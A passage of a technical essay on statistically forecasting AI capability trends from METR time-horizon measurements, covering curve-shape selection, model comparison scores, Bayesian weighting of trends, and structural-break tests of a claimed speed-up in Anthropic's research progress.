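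The same formula is a reason not to average METR's two results for Opus 4.5. The older result, 289 minutes, has a standard deviation of 0.90 doublings, and the newer one, 320 minutes, has a standard deviation of 0.54. If the correlation between them is 0.6, which is plausible for suites with so many tasks in common, the older result gets no weight. The forecaster should therefore replace 289 minutes with 320.

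Adding more benchmarks doesn't remove an error they all share. If n readings each have an error with standard deviation s, and every pair of errors has correlation r, the standard deviation of the average error is s · √(r + (1 − r)/n). When s is 0.6 and r is 0.5, that standard deviation never falls below 0.42, however many benchmarks the forecaster adds.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes one error of this kind. Benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, so they can all show similar results and still overstate what a model can do in messier work. METR's own follow-up research supports this concern: AI agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score. Similar results across benchmarks are good evidence that a model is better at benchmark-like tasks, but much weaker evidence that it is better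 at the rest of a job.

### When the tests disagree

Averaging makes sense only if both readings measure the same ability. A simple check is to divide the gap between them by its standard deviation, calculated the same way as for the gap between two models. For Opus 4.5, the gap between 289 and 200 minutes is 0.53 doublings, and its standard deviation is 1.08 if the errors are independent. The gap is therefore about half its standard deviation, which measurement error alone could easily produce.

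Google's Gemini models are a better candidate for a real difference. METR gave a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro a horizon of 39 minutes, compared with about 90 for o3 and 80 for Opus 4. The LessWrong user tdko found this worse than expected for such a good model, but noted that the model had never done especially well on SWE-bench. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 2.4 points below o3, and Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two overlap.

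One such result could be chance, but the next two models also fell short of predictions. Gemini 3 Pro had a shorter horizon than Epoch AI predicted and was 18.5% below the forum post's fitted line. Gemini 3.1 Pro's horizon was little more than half the predicted 11 hours. Google's models seem relatively weaker at METR's long software tasks than at what other benchmarks test. The forum author reasonably expected a similar shortfall for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

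A weaker pattern in the same post didn't last. Anthropic's models had been slightly below the fitted line, and several of OpenAI's had been above it. Then Opus 4.6 came in higher than the author had guessed, and GPT-5.3-Codex came in lower. A forecaster needs several misses in the same direction before adjusting predictions for a particular developer.

Results on individual tasks can show sooner where a disagreement comes from. Donahue's regression gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 9 hours instead of 12, and much of the model's advantage on METR's suite came from the five RE-Bench tasks in machine learning. Forum readers noticed in METR's charts that Opus 4.5 solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours, many of them in cybersecurity, but about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. A curve that falls steadily with task length can't represent that pattern, and a suite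 with a different mix of subjects could have given a quite different horizon.

A strength in one kind of task is still real ability. If later models keep that strength, it belongs in a forecast of METR's time horizon, and it matters even more for predicting how soon AI systems will automate machine-learning research. But it is a poor reason to bring forward a forecast for legal or office work.

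## Choosing between an exponential and a superexponential curve

All the fits so far have been straight lines on a logarithmic scale, which assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential and a straight line predicts dates that are too late. The error is small for near dates and large for distant ones, as in the earlier table of responses to a surprise.

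### The candidate shapes

Here, y is the base-2 logarithm of the time horizon h, and x is the release date in years. The other letters are fitted constants.

| Shape | Formula | What happens to the doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | y = a + b · x | Stays the same |
| Quadratic | y = a + b · x + c · x² | Shortens if c is positive, lengthens if c is negative |
| Power law | y = a + b · (x + x₀)^p | Shortens if p is above 1, lengthens if p is below 1 |
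| Infinite at a finite date | y = a + b / (x₁ − x) | Shrinks to zero at the date x₁ |
| Saturating | h = H · σ(k · (x − m)) | Nearly constant at first, then lengthens without limit as h nears the ceiling H |

Epoch AI used these formulas for the quadratic, the power law and the finite-date curve when it compared eight shapes in April 2026. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted the saturating curve to METR's data.

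The slope of the quadratic at date x is b + 2c · x doublings a year, so it changes by 2c every year. If c is positive, the doubling time keeps shrinking, but the horizon is finite on every date. On the finite-date curve, the horizon grows past any given length before x₁.

A simpler way to get a curve of that kind is to make each doubling take a fraction r less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, infinitely many doublings take a total of T/r. With a first doubling of four months and r equal to a tenth, as in the earlier table, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months.

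### A bend gives the newest point more pull

A straight line can only move up or down and tilt. A quadratic can also curl upwards at its end while staying close to the points in the middle, so the older models do less to hold it back. For n models at equal intervals, the leverage of the newest in a quadratic fit is

3(3n² − 3n + 2) / (n(n + 1)(n + 2))

| Models in the fit | Leverage in a straight-line fit | Leverage in a quadratic fit |
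|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

When a quadratic is fitted to six models, the curve moves 82% of the way from what the first five predict to the newest reading, whether or not that reading is right. A quadratic fitted to about twelve models gives the newest reading the same leverage as a straight line fitted to six.

In the five-model example, switching to a quadratic raises the leverage of Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.58 to 0.85. The next table shows the quadratic refitted for different values of that model's reading across METR's interval.

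| Reading for Opus 4.6 | Yearly change in the slope (doublings a year) | Doubling time at its release | Date of a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | −7.1 | None, because the curve is already falling | Never |
| 8 hours | −3.4 | 292 days | Never |
| 12 hours | −0.3 | 114 days | June 2027 |
| 14.5 hours | +1.2 | 89 days | November 2026 |
| 20 hours | +3.7 | 64 days | August 2026 |
| 66 hours | +12.9 | 32 days | April 2026 |

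For the same readings, the straight line's doubling time went from 154 days to 70, while the quadratic's estimates went from a decline to a doubling every month.

The fitted trend switches from decelerating to accelerating when the new model's estimate exceeds about 12.5 hours. METR's estimate was above that threshold before its March software correction and just below it afterward, so the correction turned slight acceleration into slight deceleration. Neither result means much, because with the estimate at 12 hours, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly change in slope runs from about −17 to +17 doublings a year, while the slope itself is only about three.

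Adding more models makes a bend in the trend easier to detect, but only slowly. Suppose developers release 12 models three months apart, and each reading misses the trend by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The estimated yearly change in slope then has a standard error of 0.44 doublings per year. The doubling time would have to fall from about 203 days to 87 over those 33 months for the change to be two standard errors from zero. A forecaster could easily miss a milder bend that would still matter a great deal by 2030.

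### Scoring a fit

A quadratic always fits at least as well as a straight line, since it becomes one when c is zero. Two common scores therefore charge for each extra parameter. For a least-squares fit with k parameters and a sum of squared residuals RSS,

AIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n · ln(RSS/n) + k · ln(n)

Lower scores are better for both the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). AIC is designed to pick the curve that would best predict new data of the same kind. BIC approximates how probable each curve is given the data, and it penalizes each parameter more than AIC does once there are eight or more data points.

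For the five models, with Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, the quadratic reduces the sum of squared residuals only from 0.295 to 0.294. It loses to the straight line by 2.0 points on AIC and 1.6 on BIC. That is a sensible verdict, but see what happens at the other readings. At 66 hours, AIC prefers the quadratic by 0.8 points, a negligible margin. At 5 hours, it prefers the quadratic by 9 points, which most textbooks would call strong evidence. (The usual small-sample correction to AIC can't be computed for a quadratic and five points, because it divides by zero. This is a fair warning.)

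The winning curve at 5 hours peaks at a little over five hours in December 2025 and then falls, putting the frontier at 27 minutes a year later. AIC doesn't penalize this absurd forecast because it uses only the residuals at the dates in the data, and the curve passes close to all five points.

Leave-one-out prediction is a tougher test. The forecaster removes one model, fits the curve to the others, predicts the missing reading and repeats this for every model. The straight line typically misses by 0.42 doublings and the quadratic by 0.78. But three of the five models have neighbours on both sides, so predicting them is interpolation, and only the newest model, Opus 4.6, tests a forecast. A quadratic fitted to the four 2025 models would have predicted 5.0 hours for it, and a straight line 9.1 hours. METR's reading was 12 hours.

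A curve's close fit to the existing points is weak evidence that it will forecast well, because very different formulas can fit those points almost equally well. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The terms that distinguish the formulas are small within the range of the data and grow outside it, so the data barely constrain them even though a distant forecast depends on them.

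### The February 2026 reanalysis

Jonas Moss had the same problem with METR's full task-level data. His reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, uses item-response theory, which educational testers developed to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Moss uses the same S-curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index but ties each task's difficulty to how long it takes humans.

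A task's difficulty is an average that rises with the logarithm of its human time, plus a random part. The random part is large, with one standard deviation making a task as hard for AI models as one that takes people 4.7 times as long. Each AI model's ability likewise follows a smooth curve over time, plus a random part, because models released on the same day can differ in ability. Moss tried four shapes for the smooth curve and estimated everything else in one step instead of METR's two, so uncertainty about the horizons carries through to the trend.

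The data were METR's TH1.1 results up to GPT-5.2. The dates below are posterior means, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

| Shape | Parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
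| Power law | 3 | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line had a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. At that rate, starting from GPT-5.2's horizon of about six hours, the horizon would reach 167 working hours in 2027, so Moss seems to be counting a calendar month of about 720 hours. Moss's dates therefore can't be compared with the 167-hour dates elsewhere, but the gaps between the dates from different curves can. Choosing the quadratic instead of the straight line moves the date of a one-month horizon by ten months and that of a 125-year horizon by two and a half years.

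The scores gave no basis for choosing between an exponential and a superexponential curve. Moss compared four curve shapes by their expected log predictive density under leave-one-out (ELPD-LOO), which is the sum of the log probabilities that each shape gives to held-out results when fitted to the rest of the data. The totals differed by at most about 6 points, and the shapes had nearly identical calibration. Moss concluded that forecasters have to choose based on their prior beliefs.

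The two curves may tie partly because of how the test works. If it holds out one model's result on one task, as is usual with this score, the model's ability can still be estimated from its results on all the other tasks, so the shape of the trend has little effect on the prediction. Removing all the newest models' results and predicting those would be a more relevant test, though there are far fewer models than tasks.

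The power law can curve either way, and its fitted exponent was on the superexponential side, so the data did not support a slowdown of that form. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date barely differed from the prior, so months of measurements gave Moss almost no information about when, or whether, such a date would come. Anyone who started with a different belief about the date would have ended with a different answer.

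A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 might distinguish the curve shapes, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly bent power law would fit best. When Moss added the older models, the scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. The older points also introduced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

### What became of METR's 2025 comparison

In the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues fitted linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves to horizons from 2019 to early 2025. The exponential fitted very well, with an R² of at least 0.96, while the line and the hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, fitted poorly. Because they had only 12 frontier models, they expected a curve with more parameters to overfit. They didn't claim to have excluded superexponential curves that bend more gently than the hyperbola. A double exponential,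 in which the logarithm of the horizon itself grows exponentially, is almost identical to an ordinary exponential when its bend is slight.

A high R² for an exponential fit doesn't rule out a superexponential curve. If the growth rate rose linearly over six years, so that the doubling time fell from nine months to five, a straight line fitted to the logarithms of perfectly measured data would still have an R² of about 0.995.

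Linear growth has fit the data even worse since then. A straight line through o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, drawn in minutes rather than log minutes, would have reached 6.4 hours for Opus 4.6 and 9.6 hours by early September 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and the press account of METR's November results puts GPT-6 Astra at about a working week.

The case against a bend has become weaker. After moving to TH1.1 in January 2026, METR noted that the points since 2019 looked slightly less linear on the logarithmic plot, though the doubling time hadn't changed. Epoch AI then tested how well its eight shapes forecast new models. It fitted each shape to the data up to some date, predicted the later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the shapes mainly by their errors over the following six months. A single straight line from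 2023 onwards lost on three of the four metrics, including METR's horizon.

A pair of straight lines did best on those three, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models' line was higher and two to three times as steep. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, and Epoch AI said it couldn't pin down a growth rate. The choice affects forecasts because a pair of lines implies one past change of pace and a constant doubling time from then on, while an accelerating curve implies that the doubling time will keep shrinking.

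The recent readings fit an exponential curve at least as well as a superexponential one. They rose from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 to 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra seven months later, which is 1.7 doublings, or one every 121 days. The four models from 2025 gave a doubling time of 120 days. The comparison is rough because the two readings come from different task suites and "about a working week" could mean a wide range of hours, but it shows no sign that the doubling time has kept shrinking since early 2025.

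Some of the bend in a line that starts in 2023 may come from the flat stretch Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Frontier models passed through most of that stretch between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the plot was steepest. The flat stretch can't explain all of the bend, because the Epoch Capabilities Index also sped up and doesn't use human times.

Ge and colleagues argued instead for a saturating curve. They fitted one to METR's 15 state-of-the-art models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and put its inflection point, where growth in minutes begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But the errors were in squared minutes, so a tenfold miss on GPT-2 counted for almost nothing next to a miss of an hour on a recent model. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledged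 that this difference made the comparison unfair, and that they had scored the curves on the same data they had used to fit them.

A saturating curve is halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. On the suite used in the preprint dated 9 February 2026, METR had measured 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August. An inflection point between those two readings suggests a ceiling of between three and five hours. Eleven days after the preprint, METR posted its reading for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of that model's interval is about five hours.

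They also proposed a more elaborate model in which base ability and reasoning ability each saturate and the two multiply. This one followed METR's forecast until July 2026 and then flattened. It is more interesting because it explains how successive inventions could produce steady growth that stops when the inventions do. But a model released in September 2026 had a measured time horizon of about a working week, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau beginning that summer unless another breakthrough arrived in the meantime. They had said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and the failure of their curve supports that point about fitted curves in general. Kwa and colleagues had warned in 2025 that the early part of a saturating curve looks just like an exponential, which makes the plateau practically impossible to predict.

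### The argument from an infinite horizon

If the data fit both curves about equally well, a theoretical argument might help to choose between them. Suppose developers eventually build an artificial general intelligence that can do every task a human expert can, with a success rate of at least 50%. Its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length, so its 50% horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve is finite at every date. Kwa and colleagues therefore concluded that, if anyone ever builds such a system, the long-run trend must be faster than exponential, with the horizon becoming infinite on the date the system arrives.

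AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes the same argument in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and uses it to justify a superexponential trend. A commenter on the group's blog objected that even a superintelligent system is finite, so its horizon might go from ten years to a hundred and then a thousand without ever becoming infinite. The reply was that, although exponentials are generally much more common, METR's measure is a special case.

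The objection has some force if tasks can get harder without limit. But the horizon is measured in human working time, and the argument requires only that an AI system's disadvantage relative to people disappear on long tasks. A fixed 50% success rate may not be the right standard, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a LessWrong post, instead compares models with the measured reliability of people. It finds that growth to an infinite horizon by a finite date isn't yet well supported on METR's own measure, while its human-relative measure suggests human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty. METR puts less emphasis on those human reliability figures because the participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks.

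Even if the argument is right, it only shows where the curve ends. The horizon could grow at a constant rate until it reaches a century and then jump, or its growth could already be speeding up. In a January 2026 note, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors at METR wrote that the argument is good and that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be.

The table shows why there is so little. Each row starts at 12 hours in February 2026 with a first doubling of four months.

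| Time that each doubling takes, compared with the last | Horizon in February 2027 | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 96 hours | Never |
| 2% less | 100 hours | October 2042 |
| 5% less | 108 hours | October 2032 |
| 10% less | 125 hours | June 2029 |
| 20% less | 207 hours | October 2027 |

After a year, the 2% and 10% rows are only a third of a doubling apart, although their final dates differ by 13 years. The measurement error for Opus 4.6 had a standard deviation of nearly one doubling. A new model could therefore be strong evidence against the last row, but it would barely help in choosing among the others.

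### How the AI Futures model uses the bend

The AI Futures model shows how much can depend on this one number. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI system that could replace all the coding staff of a leading AI company. The forecasters extend METR's trend to the horizon they think such a system would need. They then adjust for slower growth in computing power and staff, which bends the trend down, and for AI systems speeding up AI research, which bends it up.

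The superexponential part is separate from both adjustments. The model plots horizons against effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The doubling difficulty growth factor sets how the effective compute needed for each doubling of the horizon compares with that needed for the one before. At 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute. Below 1, each doubling needs less effective compute than the last, so growth is superexponential. Users can also set the factor above 1 to model a slowdown.

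The parameter matters so much because the target is far away. Going from 12 hours to 125 working years takes about 14 doublings, or 57 months at a constant four months each. The total falls to 31 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and rises to 81 months if each takes 5% more. The slower paths are probably delayed further in the full model, because they extend into years when computing power is expected to grow more slowly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

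New measurements have changed the forecast mainly by shortening the estimated doubling time. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) switched to TH1.1, added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, and shortened its estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A few new data points can support a shorter present doubling time, but they can't support a change to the growth factor.

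METR's simpler model leaves out the parameter. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, doesn't use time horizons and deliberately rules out superexponential growth, yet its median for 99% automation of AI research and development is still 2032. Its author suspects that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the bend. In a later update, AI Futures Project called the disagreement about the bend a huge weakness of the time-horizon method and turned to two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. Both still have to be extrapolated, so the curve's shape still matters, but it would matter less over a shorter extrapolation.

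### Carrying several shapes

A forecaster who can't identify the right curve can keep several and give each a weight. They should write down the weights before the next reading, along with each shape's prediction for the new model's release date and a standard deviation for that prediction. When the reading arrives, each weight changes according to

new weight ∝ old weight × (1/s) · exp(−e² / (2s²))

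Here e is the reading minus that shape's prediction, in doublings, and s is the standard deviation of that difference, including measurement error. The forecaster then rescales the weights to add up to 100%.

The next table applies this to Opus 4.6, using three curves fitted to the four 2025 models. The starting weights are illustrative. For simplicity, every prediction has the same s of 1.1 doublings, which combines the measurement error of 0.95 with the straight line's prediction error of 0.52.

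| Shape | Prediction | Surprise (doublings) | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 9.1 hours | +0.41 | 50% | 54% |
| Each doubling takes a tenth less time | 9.6 hours | +0.31 | 30% | 34% |
| Quadratic, which bends down here | 5.0 hours | +1.27 | 20% | 12% |

The quadratic loses two-fifths of its weight. It should have a larger s, because four points determine a quadratic so poorly, and it would then lose less. The ratio between the other two shapes barely changes, because their predictions were nearly the same. If measurement error were small enough to bring s down to 0.5, the quadratic would fall to about 1%, but the straight line would still lead the accelerating curve by 59% to 40%.

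The forecaster must score each curve on a prediction made before the new model's horizon was measured. Refitting brings every curve close to the newest point, and the most flexible curve closest, so scoring refitted curves would reward flexibility. If METR changes the task suite between the prediction and the measurement, the forecaster should first recompute the old predictions using older models' horizons on the new suite. Otherwise, the change in tasks will affect the weights given to the curves.

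Similar shapes should share one weight. Moss's quadratic and power law gave dates for the one-month horizon only two months apart, so giving each as much weight as the straight line would count acceleration twice. A forecaster should first divide the weight among slowing, steady and accelerating growth, then among the shapes within each group. The candidates should also include sudden changes of slope, and each shape needs a prior for its slope.

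A forecaster should combine the curves' probabilities rather than average their dates. The chance of a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 is the weighted average of the chances under each curve. Averaging the dates fails if one of the curves never reaches one month. If a curve that levels off below one month has 10% of the weight, there is at least a 10% chance that the horizon never reaches one month, however early the other curves reach it.

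The weights on the exponential and superexponential curves will change faster as their predictions diverge. If the first doubling takes four months on both curves, and each later doubling on the superexponential takes a tenth less time than the one before, the curves are 0.4 doublings apart after one year and 2.7 after two. Two years of readings could therefore distinguish them even with today's measurement error, provided METR has tasks long enough to measure the models.

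## Telling an outlier from a step or a lasting speed-up

A smooth curve changes the doubling time a little with every release, but a trend can also change suddenly, and the first sign is often a single high reading. The three simple explanations for such a reading are an outlier, which is a one-off error in an unchanged trend; a step, which is a permanent jump in level after which growth continues at the old slope; and a lasting speed-up, in which case the reading may be the first point on a steeper slope.

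### One point fits all three

Each explanation adds one number to the old trend. An outlier adds the size of the error, a step adds the size of the jump, and a lasting speed-up adds the extra slope. A single new point is enough to set that number exactly, so all three explanations fit the point perfectly and we can't choose between them by comparing fit. They differ only in what they predict for later models.

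Claude Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours, 0.41 doublings above the line through the four 2025 models. If growth sped up when Opus 4.5 was released 73 days earlier, it must have risen from 3.0 to 5.1 doublings a year to produce that result.

| Explanation for the 12 hours | True horizon of Opus 4.6 | Prediction for 3 September 2026 | Prediction for 5 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier | 9 hours | 30 hours | 74 hours |
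| Step | 12 hours | 40 hours | 98 hours |
| New slope | 12 hours | 90 hours | About 400 hours |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its reported horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, is much weaker evidence for a step than it looks, even though it is almost exactly what a step predicts. By September, a prediction from the four-model line has a standard error of 0.8 doublings, and the Astra reading may be as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6. Given both uncertainties, an error of 1.2 doublings would be unremarkable, and that is the gap between 40 hours and the 90 hours that the new slope predicts. METR had also changed the task suite since the earlier readings.

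A forecaster can check whether a model's result is an outlier by testing the same model on new tasks, without waiting for the next release. Telling a step from a lasting speed-up requires results from later models.

### How long the wait is

Suppose growth goes from three doublings a year to six. The gap between the new trend and the old one then grows by three doublings a year, reaching 0.75 doublings after three months and 1.5 after six. The error in a single reading is typically about 0.5 doublings for a well-measured model, but for Opus 4.6 it was 0.95, which is larger than the three-month gap. The gap would take four months to reach twice the typical error and nearly eight months to reach twice the error for Opus 4.6.

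Several readings together give better evidence than one. The table shows the average strength of the evidence for the faster slope, in standard errors, assuming one new model every three months. Two standard errors is the usual minimum for taking a difference seriously.

| Months since the change | Gap (doublings) | Against the old trend, error 0.5 | Against the old trend, error 0.95 | Against a step, error 0.5 | Against a step, error 0.95 |
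|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 6 | 1.50 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 11.1 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

Showing that the old trend has ended takes six to nine months. Showing that growth has sped up, rather than that capability rose once by a fixed amount, takes nine to fifteen months. It takes longer because a single step could also explain the average gap between the new models and the old trend. Only the slope among the new models can distinguish a speed-up from a step, and a few models released close together give a poor estimate of that slope. The times in the table are also optimistic, because they assume that the old trend and the date of the change are known and that the models' errors are independent.

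Small steps are even harder to detect. If Opus 4.6 marked a step of 0.41 doublings, a forecaster would need about six later models with errors of 0.5 to distinguish it from no change, or 22 with errors of 0.95. The trend would probably have changed in some other way by then.

### Testing for a break

Statisticians call a sudden change in a trend a structural break. When the date is known in advance, the standard method is the Chow test, which compares the fit of one unbroken line with that of a line allowed to change at that date:

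F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂) / q) / (RSS₂ / (n − k))

RSS₁ is the sum of squared residuals for the unbroken line, and RSS₂ is the sum for the broken one. The break adds q parameters (one for a step or a change of slope, two for both), k is the total number of parameters in the broken fit, and n is the number of models. A large F means the break reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than q extra parameters normally would.

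In the five-model fit, a break just before Opus 4.6 lowers the sum of squared residuals from 0.295 to 0.225. With n = 5, k = 3 and q = 1, F is about 0.6, while the 5% threshold for so few models is 18.5. Because only one point follows the break, F is the same for an outlier, a step or a change of slope at Opus 4.5, and it equals the square of the ratio of the surprise to the prediction's standard error. If Opus 4.6 had measured 66 hours, F would have been about 31, well above the threshold, but the test still could not have distinguished between the three explanations.

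Usually nobody knows the date of a break, so an analyst tests every plausible date and keeps the largest F-statistic. Each added date raises the chance of mistaking random error for a break. Eight independent tests at the 5% level would have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

The largest F therefore needs a higher threshold. For long series without a trend, the usual 5% threshold for one changed parameter rises from 3.8 to about 8.7 when the search covers the middle 70% of the data. This means the estimated change must be about three standard errors from zero instead of about two. With the higher threshold, the wait for ruling out a step in the table above rises from nine months to twelve with the smaller error, and from fifteen to eighteen with the larger.

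That threshold is only a guide here, because model releases form a short series with a strong trend. Simulating the p-value is safer. The analyst generates artificial readings from an unbroken line at the real release dates, adds random errors of the right size and runs the whole search on them. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of searches whose largest F exceeds the largest F from the real data. The search should leave at least three models on either side of a candidate date, because a break with only one model after it is just a single surprising result.

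As with a start date, an analyst can avoid the penalty by taking the break date from an event outside the chart, or by proposing a break and then testing it only on later models.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most closely watched recent claim of a lasting speed-up. Scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, show a 1.9-fold speed-up since October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Using these scores and evidence that Anthropic redacted, METR judged progress to be about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

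METR also wrote that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This comparison is easier to picture than a ratio of slopes but less useful for a forecast, because a year's total progress includes any step that year.

Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the line steepens in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. That is a reason from outside the chart to think the change is real, but it would be stronger if someone had named the date before the line steepened.

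The published interval doesn't allow for a search over dates. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models in the fit. Still, such a search is unlikely to explain the whole result. Judging by the lower half of the interval on a logarithmic scale, 1.9 is more than five standard errors from no change, well past the stricter threshold of about three.

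The scale itself is a bigger worry, because the distance between two strong models on the AECI depends on the estimated difficulty of the hardest tasks. METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed. According to Brinsa, the resulting estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there is almost no speed-up. New models would not necessarily settle this, because if the scale exaggerates differences between the strongest models, steady progress will look like a speed-up however many models are included.

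The result changed less when METR tried different statistical methods, changed the benchmarks or left out certain models. Rodriguez reports that nearly every version still gave around twice the old rate. These checks make it unlikely that one odd model or benchmark produced the result, but they don't rule out a distorted scale, which would affect all the models.

### The newest points

In comments on METR's chart, dprkay mentions ten models from Opus 4.5 onwards, including four unreleased versions. These are enough to estimate a slope, but they aren't ten separate tests of it. For example, Model 3 appears twice, once as an early version.

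The unreleased models are also very recent, so they have the most leverage on the later slope. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Without the newest of them, the best available comparison is the earlier 1.7 from Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5. A system card is the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks. thezvi recalls that the card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up in Anthropic's research at 1.5 or more.

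The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the interval, but its direction is informative. If METR changed only the models and kept the same break date, as its explanation suggests, then the added models were a fair test of a break that someone had already proposed. They were above the line implied by the earlier estimate. Brinsa reports that, because of these models, METR considered a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump.

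Dating unreleased models differently from public ones can create a false speed-up. Suppose an analyst dates public models by their release and unreleased ones by when staff began using them, two months before a release would have come. The newest points would then be plotted two months too early, making the trend line steeper. METR used the day a model became available to most Anthropic employees, which lets released and unreleased models share a timeline.

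METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons it may have overestimated the speed-up, in the text reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. If Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than its pace before October 2025, the later slope would be 1.6 times normal instead of 1.9. METR also lists the AECI's concentration on tasks whose answers can be checked. However, METR may have underestimated the speed-up by giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

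None of this can reliably separate ratios just below 2 from ratios just above it, although one of Anthropic's safety commitments depends on that distinction. In August, the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version of that report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The main benchmark estimate has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful.

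### A step at Claude Mythos

The competing account starts with Claude Mythos Preview. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, it reported that its frontier had risen by 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, based on a line through eight models. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress, but Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it.

If only the slope had changed, the extra 5.8 points in the roughly two months after Opus 4.6 would mean growth of nearly 50 points a year. Later models didn't keep up that pace, since the trend dprkay reads from METR's chart is about 29 points a year, so at least part of the Mythos result was a jump or an error. Opus 4.7's return to the old line is consistent with either an error or a jump confined to Mythos, which is a larger kind of model than Opus.

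*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos result, explains why the jump might be temporary. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of computing power for Mythos, progress could slow again in later models as computing power returns to its trend. It also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would make its own index higher than an independent one.

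A step can pass for a change of slope if the fit doesn't allow for steps. Suppose an analyst fits a line that may bend in October 2025 but not jump. If a step of size δ comes c years after the bend, and the data cover T years with models spread evenly over them, the step adds about

1.5 · δ · (T² − c²) / T³

points a year to the later slope. With a step of 5.8 points half-way through a one-year window, that is 6.5 points a year. On an old slope of 13.6, the fit would show growth at 1.5 times the old rate even though the slope had not changed at all.

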